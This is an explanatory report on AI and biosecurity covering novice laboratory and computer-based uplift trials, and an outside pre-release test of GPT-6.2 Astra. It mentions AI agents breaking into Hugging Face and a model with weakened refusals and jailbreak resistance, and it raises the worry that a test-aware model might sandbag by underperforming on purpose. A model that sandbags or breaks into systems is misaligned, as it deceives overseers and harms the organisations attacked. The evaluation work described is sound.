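Project Glasswing assumed that defenders who find a flaw first can repair it, and software is well suited to this. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a competition run by DARPA, a research agency of the US military, in which one AI system found 77% of the artificial flaws in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%. Once an engineer has written a patch, every computer that runs the program can install a copy.

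Nobody can repair the human body in this way. Noah Smith, who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, argues that we don't understand the body well enough, or have enough ability to change it, to make it nearly impregnable. A vaccine is the closest thing to a patch, but it usually protects against only one disease. Developers have to discover, test and manufacture it, and get people to accept it. Testing is slow partly because an injection can't be undone, whereas a software company can quickly withdraw a faulty patch.

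The contrast is less sharp in practice. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving cyber defenders early access to AI, notes that patching software after its release can take a long time. Glasswing ran into the same delay, mostly because maintainers lacked time and staff. But in biology, defenders may have plenty of both and still not know how to make a working vaccine.

### The laboratory between an answer and an attack

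A model with the right tools can carry out a cyberattack itself. OpenAI's agents did this in July when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that cyberattacks don't require goods that governments can easily regulate, whereas making a new biological weapon requires access to a laboratory.

War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, by a researcher who works with biological design tools, argues that a trained technician would still have to make any AI-designed virus, so an AI agent could not get one just by placing orders, with people barely noticing. When Stanford researchers used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria, they had to do a good deal of work by hand to turn the designs into real viruses. The designs that worked were at least 92% identical to an existing virus.

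This barrier is lower than it may sound. The researcher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the necessary laboratory skills. Automated laboratories may become more common in the 2030s, and better software also reduces laboratory work. In 2022, before AI improved the process, about one in a thousand proteins designed to bind to a target did. By 2025, with AI, about half did. With fewer attempts, a team needs fewer people and less money. The same improvement makes medicines cheaper to develop, and the researcher expects these tools to deliver cures before they cause harm.

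Biological threats require laboratory work, which gives governments places to intervene that they lack in cybersecurity. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* explains that someone would have to turn a digital design into physical genetic material, assemble it correctly and test it. Each stage is an opportunity to reduce the risk. The developers of Evo 2 also added an earlier safeguard by leaving viruses that infect humans out of its training data.

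But it also means that restrictions on frontier models may achieve less. According to War on the Rocks, slowing these models down or strengthening their safeguards probably would not prevent biological threats the way it would prevent cyber threats. The most important biological design tools are specialised and cost a fraction as much to make as frontier models, so more people can make them. This is a serious problem for any plan that concentrates on chatbots, including much of SecureBio's. The problem applies mostly to skilled users, though. A novice who needs an AI agent to choose and run a design tool still depends on a general-purpose model, and restrictions on that model could stop them.

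### A threshold that is harder to see

AISI watched Claude Mythos Preview take over a simulated company network, which is the same kind of task the model would perform in a real attack. But someone testing a model's knowledge of biology mostly sees answers to questions, and has to guess how much those answers would help a person in a laboratory.

SecureBio therefore expects dangerous biological capabilities to appear gradually, as models become more helpful with more parts of the work. There may be no single test that a model suddenly passes. Chan and colleagues found that developers and policymakers have not agreed on clear boundaries for which capabilities create the greatest risks.

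Test scores can understate or overstate the danger a model poses. SecureBio combines several tests into one index, on which frontier models have steadily improved. Some newer models nevertheless score below older ones from the same family because they refuse risky questions, so their scores understate what they could do for someone who got around their safeguards. A reader of SecureBio's article raised the opposite concern, asking how anyone could show that a higher score made a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory and did not just mean that the model was better at tests. The article's plan for standard tests would make scores easier to compare, but those tests could have the same weakness.

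Tests of biological capability are hard to check against real attacks, because successful biological attacks are very rare. Cyberattacks happen constantly, so defenders can see whether attackers are using a new capability. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that "most people don't want to do terrorism". Few would-be terrorists have the expertise and resources for a biological attack. Until an AI-enabled attack succeeds, defenders can't tell whether AI is not much help or nobody capable has tried.

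Executive Order 14409 uses a single threshold to decide which models the government should review. Biology would probably need several levels, with identity checks starting well before anyone was confident that a model could help cause a catastrophe. Starting that early would restrict some harmless models, so evaluators would need a way to move a model down a level if the evidence proved weak.

### Mistakes that can spread

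A contagious pathogen multiplies and spreads after its release. Some biological weapons, such as ricin, do not, and harm only the people directly exposed to them. Some malicious software also spreads by itself, but engineers can disconnect an infected computer, erase it and restore it from a backup.

In 2025 Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND compared the advantages of attackers and defenders in biology. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of their report, lists four advantages for attackers:

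- Pathogens spread faster than people can develop and distribute treatments.
- Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while defending against it costs billions.
- An attacker can choose one pathogen, while defenders have to prepare for over 1,500 known ones and any number of engineered variants.
- An attacker can fail repeatedly and try again, while one failure by defenders could be catastrophic.

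Defenders' one advantage is that they can work openly, with more money, better equipment and more access to scientific knowledge than attackers. RAND's researchers concluded that biology currently favours the attacker, and that the defenders' advantage could shrink as the technology becomes cheaper.

Counting four advantages against one shows little about how large each one is. The last two also apply to cybersecurity, where an attacker needs only one flaw and can keep looking for it. Each failed attempt at a biological attack also uses up materials and gives the police another chance to notice. The real differences from cybersecurity are the speed at which a disease can spread and the cost of stopping it.

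Governments have more reason to check a model's biological capabilities before release than its cyber capabilities, because withdrawing the model afterwards would be less effective. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours of the government's demand, which would have limited further attacks if the model had been dangerous. Withdrawing a biological model would also stop new users, but it would not stop the spread of a contagious pathogen that somebody had already released. Governments also have to consider the harm that waiting can do, which in biology includes delaying medicines for people who are ill now.

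### Can vaccines keep up?

Kevin Esvelt, an evolutionary engineer at MIT, thinks defenders could not rely on vaccines against a capable attacker. In a September post that Noahpinion quotes, he imagines someone with a design model that can produce a thousand new versions of a virus, each able to evade existing immunity. Even if only 0.1% of the designs worked, the attacker could expect one success. Defenders would then need a vaccine for a virus they had never seen, while the attacker could keep producing more.

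The arithmetic supports a slightly weaker claim than Esvelt's, which is that vaccines would "reliably fail". If each design had an independent 0.1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of a thousand worked would be about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and all of them would fail about 37% of the time. The designs would probably not be independent either, since an error in the model could affect all of them. And a virus that works in a laboratory may not spread well between people. Esvelt also says that no such model exists yet. But his central point still holds, because an attacker who is willing to fail many times doesn't need a very good model.

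Defenders can use AI to prepare for variants too. Harvard Medical School describes EVE-Vax, a model that predicts how a virus's surface proteins may change as it mutates. Researchers used it to design proteins for possible future versions of the virus that causes Covid-19, which could help them develop vaccines before those versions appear. This only partly answers Esvelt, because the model was built to anticipate natural evolution, while the attacker he describes would choose changes because defenders had not expected them.

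Commentators also disagree about how unfamiliar an engineered virus would be. The War on the Rocks researcher thinks that AI can alter existing viruses in dangerous ways but cannot invent entirely new ones, and that the best defence is therefore to get better at handling pandemics of known viruses. Ramez Naam, a futurist who debated the subject with Smith, doubts that even AI could make a virus capable of ending civilisation. If they are right, vaccines for known families of viruses would cover much of the danger, but these vaccines would be less useful if Esvelt is right about what future models will be able to do.

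Even a vaccine that works may come too late. The G7 has endorsed a target of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. Jeff Coller, in *We Aren't Ready for the New Age of Biological Threats*, argues that this is too slow because it is based on a natural outbreak that starts in one place. The first sign of an engineered pathogen might be patients who are already ill. If infections doubled every week, 100 cases could double 14 times in 100 days, reaching about 1.6 million. Real outbreaks slow down as people change their behaviour, but vaccinating everyone would take more time after the vaccine was ready.

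Coller wants a permanent version of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that paid for Covid-19 vaccine factories before anyone knew which vaccine would work. Scientists designed one candidate within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and the first doses were available by the end of 2020. Most of that time was spent on the steps after design, so AI that designs vaccines faster would save only a few days unless testing and manufacturing also sped up.

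### Defences that work against any pathogen

Other defences do not depend on knowing which pathogen is coming. An airborne virus has to reach people through the air, whatever changes an attacker has made to its surface. Filters and ultraviolet light can remove or kill germs in indoor air, and respirators can stop people breathing them in. Suppose a respirator lets through 1% of particles in either direction. If an infected person and the person next to them both wear one, only one particle in 10,000 gets through both. Producing a thousand variants would not help an attacker much against these defences.

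Early detection can work in a similar way. An ordinary test looks for a particular pathogen, so it can miss a new one. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so scientists can notice something unfamiliar becoming more common. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center recommends approving metagenomic tests for diagnosis, upgrading wastewater and air monitoring nationwide, including in rural areas, and using AI to combine the results with data from clinics. If infections were doubling weekly and these measures detected an outbreak three weeks earlier, the response would begin with an eighth as many cases.

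These defences are also hard to misuse. Moulange makes this point in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* about detection and tracing an attack to the people responsible. Neither helps an attacker, and the prospect of being identified may deter one. It would probably deter a state more than someone who expected to die in the attack.

The case for these measures is strong, but they have to be in place beforehand. Respirators protect people only if they have been distributed and are worn properly. Cleaning the air in offices does not protect people at home. A disease that spreads for a long time before causing symptoms might go unnoticed unless sampling is constant. Smith, who recommends a similar set of measures alongside controls on laboratories, says he does not know whether they would be enough. The measures do reduce the advantage that Esvelt describes, because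 defenders no longer have to guess which variant an attacker will choose.

### Which parts of the cyber approach carry over

Testing models before release is the proposal that carries over best from cybersecurity to biology. The reasons for it are the same in both fields, and stronger in biology because mistakes may be harder to reverse. The tests need a different design, however. They have to measure how much a model helps a person and what it can do when connected to biological tools, and they have to start early because laboratory experiments take longer than attacks on a simulated network.

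Managed access also applies to biology, but it requires more checks there. The Cyber Verification Program can check that someone works in security. A biology programme would also need to keep checking where a person works, what they are working on and whether their laboratory is secure. *Perspective: Lessons from Cybersecurity for Biological AI Safety and Regulation*, a paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, recommends borrowing "zero trust" from cybersecurity. Under zero trust, security engineers assume that an intruder may already be inside the network and keep verifying every user, whereas they used to protect the network's edge and trust everyone inside it. This would help with insiders, whom a single identity check cannot stop.

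Access can also be limited to the abilities each user needs. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that companies might limit the biological abilities of models they give to cyber defenders, who don't need those abilities. The same reasoning should apply to the hacking abilities of models given to biologists.

The NeurIPS paper also recommends that organisations share information about threats, as security companies do. This works for some information, such as the name of a customer who has placed suspicious orders with several suppliers, but badly for the details of a dangerous biological design. In cybersecurity, publishing a flaw after a patch exists helps people protect themselves, and the 90-day deadline puts pressure on whoever has to repair it. If someone discovered a way to make a virus evade immunity, no company could fix the problem in 90 days, and publication would mainly help attackers.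 Biologists would need a private way to report such discoveries, with someone responsible for deciding who should see them.

Early access for defenders would have to change the most to work for biology. A software company that gets a new model eight months early can use it to find flaws in its code and fix many of them. A vaccine developer might find a promising candidate in that time, but the vaccine would still need trials and a factory. Air filters, respirators and wastewater monitoring need hardly any help from a frontier model, but they do need funding. Coller wants Congress to fund his programme through a law that would outlast several administrations, even if the programme goes unused for decades. Glasswing cost the US government very little by comparison, because Anthropic supplied the model and companies repaired their own software.

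## What trials with novices show about AI help in biology

A written test measures what a model knows, so anyone deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold still has to guess how much it would help a person. The most direct way to find out is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to get AI or only the internet, then compare how many in each group complete a harmless task.

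In February 2026, two research teams published trials with novices, and the results seem to conflict. Novices with AI answered difficult biology questions far better than novices without it, but they were no more likely to finish the work in a real laboratory.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

The laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, call it the largest and longest of its kind. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind a chatbot.) Active Site, a non-profit research group, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological sciences. Active Site randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet, and the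 other 76 to use the internet alone.

The participants came in for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks to work on five tasks that together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used does not cause disease. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

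The team registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The team also blocked chatbots on the internet group's devices. Four people in that group reported using AI occasionally anyway, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions. The AI group's models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much the models could help a novice, which may be more help than their developers would allow the public to get.

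The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

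Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed the step. The 21 results are weaker evidence than they seem because they are not independent, since anyone who gets further through a task has also completed the earlier steps. The cell-growing result for regular attenders also calls for some caution, because it excludes people who dropped out and was one of many comparisons. Still, most of the results favor the AI group, and it is reasonable to read them as showing a modest benefit.

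### What four successes against five can show

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect. When hardly anyone succeeds, power is low, because a real difference between the groups may be only a few people. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

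The team had expected many more people to finish, and chose the group sizes assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Hong and colleagues later calculated that, with so few completions, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio of 2 would mean that AI raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, an increase the trial would probably have missed. By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

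Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combined results from all five tasks and allowed for differences in task difficulty and people's skill. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than one they had. The trial produced several estimates, each a ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's. A ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference.

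| What the ratio measures | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Observed completion of the three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Modelled completion of the three core tasks | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Modelled success on a typical single task | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The claim that AI made novices about 1.4 times as successful comes from the last row. Its interval runs from a ratio of 0.74, meaning AI reduced success by about a quarter, to 2.62, meaning AI made novices more than two and a half times as successful. (The first row ends at the same number by coincidence.) The interval includes 1, so the trial does not establish that AI helped, although the statistical model gives an 85.5% probability that it did. The interval also includes 2, so the trial does not rule out that AI doubled a novice's chance of success. A very large effect is unlikely, because if the model's assumptions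 are right, there is only about a 2.5% chance that the true ratio was above 2.62.

The same ratio can mean different things depending on how hard the task is. More than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, so AI could not have doubled the success rate on that task. On a task that only 5% of people complete, a ratio of 2.62 would raise the rate to about 13%. Most people would still fail, but the extra successes could matter if many people tried.

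The result surprised many experts. In a companion study, subject specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) had forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Their forecast for the AI group was far too high. But the forecasts imply that the AI group would be 2.25 times as likely to succeed as the internet group, and that ratio lies inside all three intervals in the table. The trial therefore showed that laboratory work was harder for novices than experts had thought, but not that the experts were wrong about how much AI multiplies a novice's chances.

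The upper limit of 2.62 also applies only to the models, people and conditions in this trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Some conditions made the work easier than it would be for an attacker, because Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine them into a complete project. Other conditions made it harder, because participants had only eight weeks and could not study outside their sessions or ask another person for help.

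Even a precise measure of uplift would not give the risk of an attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. This is a judgement, but it suggests that the forecasters saw laboratory skill as one barrier among several.

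### Wrong advice from the models

Some people took the trial as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects against misuse, since the models had done well on written tests and their users had still failed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published on 6 November 2026 by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND, complicates this view. It compares the participants' conversations with AI models to what they did in the laboratory.

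The researchers looked closely at the DNA-assembly task. Before starting at the bench, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and pick a suitable way to join them. They could do all of this on a computer, so it should be the kind of work where a language model helps most.

In the original analysis, requesting the right materials did not look like much of a problem. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the trial team recorded 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the assembly, so it seemed that the other 44 had a good plan but failed in the lab.

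However, many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks to see which pieces people had used in their last attempt. Only 33 had used the right ones, and four of those had joined them incorrectly, which left 29 people with a plan that could have worked. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the practical part was 41%, about twice the 21% calculated from the original figures.

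The true rate for novices in general may be lower than 41%, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 did not succeed, so a lack of practical skill was still a serious barrier. But of the 60 people who had requested materials, slightly more had an unworkable plan (31) than a workable one (29).

Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, describes the same problem in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", and novices were poorly equipped to spot the errors.

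Whether novices were held back by wrong advice or by a lack of practical skill matters for policy, because AI developers can fix wrong advice more easily. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and they handle badly written questions better. If so, a new trial could find more uplift even if laboratory work is just as hard. As an evaluator, SecureBio has some interest in this conclusion, but the counts from the notebooks are good evidence that the 2025 models gave poor help. The claim about newer models is less certain until someone tests whether novices with better advice finish more of the work.

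### Novices at a computer

The second trial involved no laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people on eight sets of computer-based ("in silico") biology problems relevant to biosecurity. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models.

Two groups of biology novices took part. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, switching between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds did longer tasks that required programming. Most did one task, either with AI or without. Participants had plenty of time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those with AI could compare answers from several models.

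Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The paper labels this interval as one for an odds ratio, which makes the effect sound larger than the change in accuracy. Accuracy rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to a little over 17%. That is still a large improvement, and the lower end of the interval is far above 1.

The novices with AI also did better than experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it scored 5.1%, and experts scored about 22%. These results show that AI helped people produce correct answers in a field they had not studied. They do not show that a novice with a chatbot knows more than a virologist, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI.

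AI did not help in every case. In one long task, the researchers gave everyone the published paper the problem was based on, and people with AI scored 53%, compared with 58% for those without. Zhang and colleagues suspect that one of the main ways AI helps novices is by finding the right paper, and that giving it to everyone removed this advantage. That is plausible, but the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and models sometimes refused to answer.

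Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices using AI scored 25%. Many novices apparently failed to get the models' best answers or to recognise good ones. The trial's results therefore probably understate what a more skilled user could have done with the same models.

Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Some of these people had previously tested language models, and those who didn't mention difficulty may still have had some. The result applies to the safeguards in place in 2025, and several companies have tightened theirs since.

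### Why test scores and laboratory results differ

Both trials used models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models can't explain why the results differed. Chan and colleagues conclude that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The two trials are consistent with this, but they also measured success differently. Participants in the computer trial could get some questions right even if they got others wrong, while those in the laboratory had to complete three long tasks, and one undetected mistake could ruin days of work.

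The transcripts also show that many participants in the laboratory trial went wrong at a step they could have done entirely on a computer, so the divide between digital and physical work is not so neat. They still had to work out what to ask the AI and judge its answer. The questions in a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) are usually written by experts, who use the right technical terms and include all the necessary information, whereas a novice may leave out the detail the answer depends on.

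Hong and colleagues found other signs that participants had trouble using AI well. Participants with AI sent it an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% of them never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model identify a problem. Those who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at the cell-growing task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching a procedure teaches things that a written explanation leaves out. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

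Participants had four hours of training in using AI before the trial. A determined attacker could spend much longer learning, which is another reason not to treat the trial's result as an upper limit on misuse.

Since then, models have continued to improve on written tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the latest models scored between 55% and 61% by May 2026, according to the Hindustan Times, about the level of teams of leading virologists. Several newer benchmarks try to get closer to the decisions that people make in a laboratory, and on these the models look less impressive:

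- *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), published in August, tests reasoning about laboratory procedures. Models did well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence, but worse when the answer depended on tacit knowledge or on an expert's sense of the best approach.
- Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records from 20 real research decisions and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria.

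The agents in the second test could usually interpret earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. Novices had a similar problem with the 2025 models, which could provide useful knowledge to someone who knew what to ask for. The test was limited because each agent tried each task only once, and the criteria came from the original laboratory's decisions, which may not always have been the only good choices.

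Two benchmarks from 2026 test AI models without involving a person doing lab work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) tests planning for DNA work and warns that it does not directly measure whether models improve experimental results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) aims to be more realistic by building 100 tasks on raw laboratory data, because the tidy images chosen for scientific papers may not prepare a model for failed experiments and conflicting results.

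Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that working scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Google sells AI to researchers, so it had little reason to play down the benefits. But these scientists are already trained in doing experiments, and AI might help novices more or less than it helps them.

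### No published laboratory trial of 2026 models

As of the end of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with models from 2026. The most recent models in the 2025 trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which participants received only in its last few weeks. Any claim about how much today's models help novices in the laboratory is therefore an extrapolation from models more than a year old.

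The closest recent study is a small trial described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) by the AI company Reflection. Novices used either an early version of Reflection's Beam model or Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available, to write plans for making a dangerous virus. Assessors gave the plans written with Beam lower scores, but nobody tested any of the plans in a laboratory.

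Reflection wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from models already available, and Kimi K3 is a sensible comparison for that question. But the result doesn't show how much either model helps compared with the internet alone. If every company compared its new model only with the last one released, the risk could rise a little each time without any company finding a significant increase. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, but they are at an early stage.

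### The cost and delay of physical trials

In a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, one of the people who ran the 2025 laboratory trial says it cost $1.9 million. This is within the range of well-known biology benchmarks, one of which cost an estimated $0.4 million and another $2.9 million. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but the writer points out that models now surpass experts on most benchmarks within months, after which a benchmark can no longer show that a model is safe.

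Time was a bigger problem than money. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, designing and piloting the tasks, obtaining ethical approval and recruiting participants. The participants then together spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The results appeared six months after it ended, and the analysis of the transcripts took almost nine months more.

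Software trials can be much quicker than laboratory trials, in which cells take days to grow. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), researchers gave each participant one of two models and eight hours to make a program run faster. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that others reached in eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6. This was only a pilot, but it directly compared two generations of recent models.

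Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Even the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 gives the government to review cyber capabilities would be too short for an eight-week trial. The METR post therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from any one release, and using the results to check whether the quicker benchmarks are reliable. Most of the costs are fixed, so including another model would be fairly cheap. But splitting the same number of people among more models would make each group smaller, and the groups in the 2025 trial were already too small.

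Future trials could get more information from each participant by focusing more on intermediate steps. Active Site notes that success rates on individual tasks were closer to 50%, which makes differences between groups easier to detect. But results on an individual task are weaker evidence of whether someone could complete the whole project.

Running trials between releases works only if companies can act on the results. If a trial shows that a model on a company's own servers is more dangerous than expected, the company can strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer can do neither with copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. For open-weight models, someone would have to run the trial before release, or the developer would have to rely on benchmarks and accept more uncertainty.

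Trials with novices also leave out the skilled groups that some experts consider the more immediate risk. Testing whether AI helps a team of specialists design something new would be harder, because specialists are difficult to recruit and researchers have no established procedure to measure success against. Such a trial would also need closer oversight, since its results could themselves be dangerous.

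The METR post advises developers to start work on stronger safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Classifiers for biological and other severe risks probably took teams of engineers months to build. Developing them early would give companies time to find weaknesses and make their models refuse fewer legitimate scientific questions.

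## Testing before release: the outside assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

Companies are unlikely to delay a finished model for an eight-week laboratory trial, so outside testers mostly use written questions and computer tasks that take days. SecureBio used both to test GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. It found a weakness in the model's safeguards, and OpenAI corrected the weakness before releasing the model in November 2026.

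### How much time there was for a fix

The dates below come from the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, which SecureBio published on 2 December 2026, about two weeks after the model came out.

| Date | Event | Days left before release |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access to the model | 22 |
| 30 October | SecureBio delivers its first findings | 18 |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies new configurations | 11 |
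| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report | 4 |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model | 0 |

SecureBio found the weakness in only four days. OpenAI then had 18 days before the release and spent the first seven preparing new configurations, which SecureBio had another week to test. This was enough time because the problem was in how the model responded to certain requests, which a developer can change fairly quickly.

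A problem that first appeared in the final report would have been much harder to deal with. SecureBio delivered that report on a Friday and OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday, which left a weekend and one full working day to make and test any fix without postponing the release. On a schedule this tight, a developer can realistically act only on the early findings.

The schedule still allowed more time than the earlier one for GPT-5.5, which SecureBio could access for only a week, from April 2 to 9, 2026. A week is long enough to run a set of tests but leaves little time to test a repaired version.

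### Why testers need versions without safeguards

If a tester asks the public version of a model a dangerous question and gets a refusal, the tester can't be sure whether the model learned to refuse during training or a separate classifier blocked the request. The tester also can't learn from the refusal what the model could do for someone who got past both safeguards.

OpenAI therefore gave SecureBio several versions of the same underlying model:

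- Versions with all the safeguards of the public product show what an ordinary user would get.
- A version with the biological classifiers switched off shows whether the model itself refuses.
- A "railfree" version, which OpenAI did not release, has no biological safeguards at all and shows what the model is able to do.

The version of GPT-6.2 Astra without classifiers refused only 2.1% of SecureBio's requests for help with getting around a biosecurity control. Earlier OpenAI models tested in the same way, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused them all. In some cases GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the dangerous part of the request with something harmless and then helped, but SecureBio thought a user could still apply some of that help to a dangerous case.

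In the versions with full safeguards, classifiers blocked every one of these requests throughout the assessment. A tester who had seen only those versions would have missed the weakness in the model's own refusals. That weakness mattered because users sometimes find ways around classifiers and companies may switch them off for trusted customers, which would leave the model's own refusals as the main protection.

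After hearing about the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all the requests even with the classifiers off. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the problem for requests of this kind, but weaker evidence about other dangerous requests, because a developer that knows which test a model failed can train it specifically for that test. New questions on related subjects would be a better check.

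OpenAI also reported a wider problem in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, so the company adjusted what both models would refuse. The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### What the capability scores show

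SecureBio found no sudden jump in biological ability. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the version without classifiers scored about 61%, roughly three percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra and far above the 21.6% scored by experts. It also scored about 61% on a newer edition that is harder to pass with shortcuts. The model did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on a test about human pathogens, but worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge.

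SecureBio also tested longer tasks, including one in which an agent had to reproduce published biological AI tools from the papers that described them. The railfree version achieved between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published performance, depending on the tool. SecureBio's virologists also questioned the model themselves, which can reveal problems that a fixed set of questions misses.

All these scores depend on how a tester counts refusals. A model that refuses 20 of 100 questions and answers 60 of the other 80 correctly would score 60% if refusals count as wrong, 75% if the tester leaves them out, and 80% if they count as right. SecureBio left refusals out of its knowledge scores for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI sometimes counts them as right, to allow for ability that safety training may hide.

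Whether refusals count as correct answers can decide whether a model appears to cross a threshold. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra for approved organisations, scored 78.3% on a biological knowledge test when refusals did not count as correct and 85.0% when they did. OpenAI's indicative threshold for high capability on that test was 80%. GPT-6 Astra has the same parameters but refuses more questions, and it scored 63.3% when refusals did not count as correct.

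A model may also do worse on a test because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. The blogger thezvi worries that such a model might deliberately underperform on dangerous subjects, which researchers call sandbagging. He has no direct evidence that this happened in the biology tests, but if it did, even tests of a version without safeguards would make the model look less capable than it is.

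### How the Bio Capabilities Index works

SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index combines the results of several biological tests into one number for each model, which makes it easier to see whether models are becoming more capable overall. The tests range from solving laboratory problems to writing code for laboratory machines.

SecureBio uses the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability from the research organisation Epoch AI. The method treats a score as the result of two things, the model's ability and the test's difficulty. In its basic form the equation is:

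expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. If a is 1 and the model's ability is one unit above the test's difficulty, the expected score is about 73%. On a test two units harder, its expected score is about 27%. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. This makes it possible to compare two models that took different tests, as long as scores from other models link those tests.

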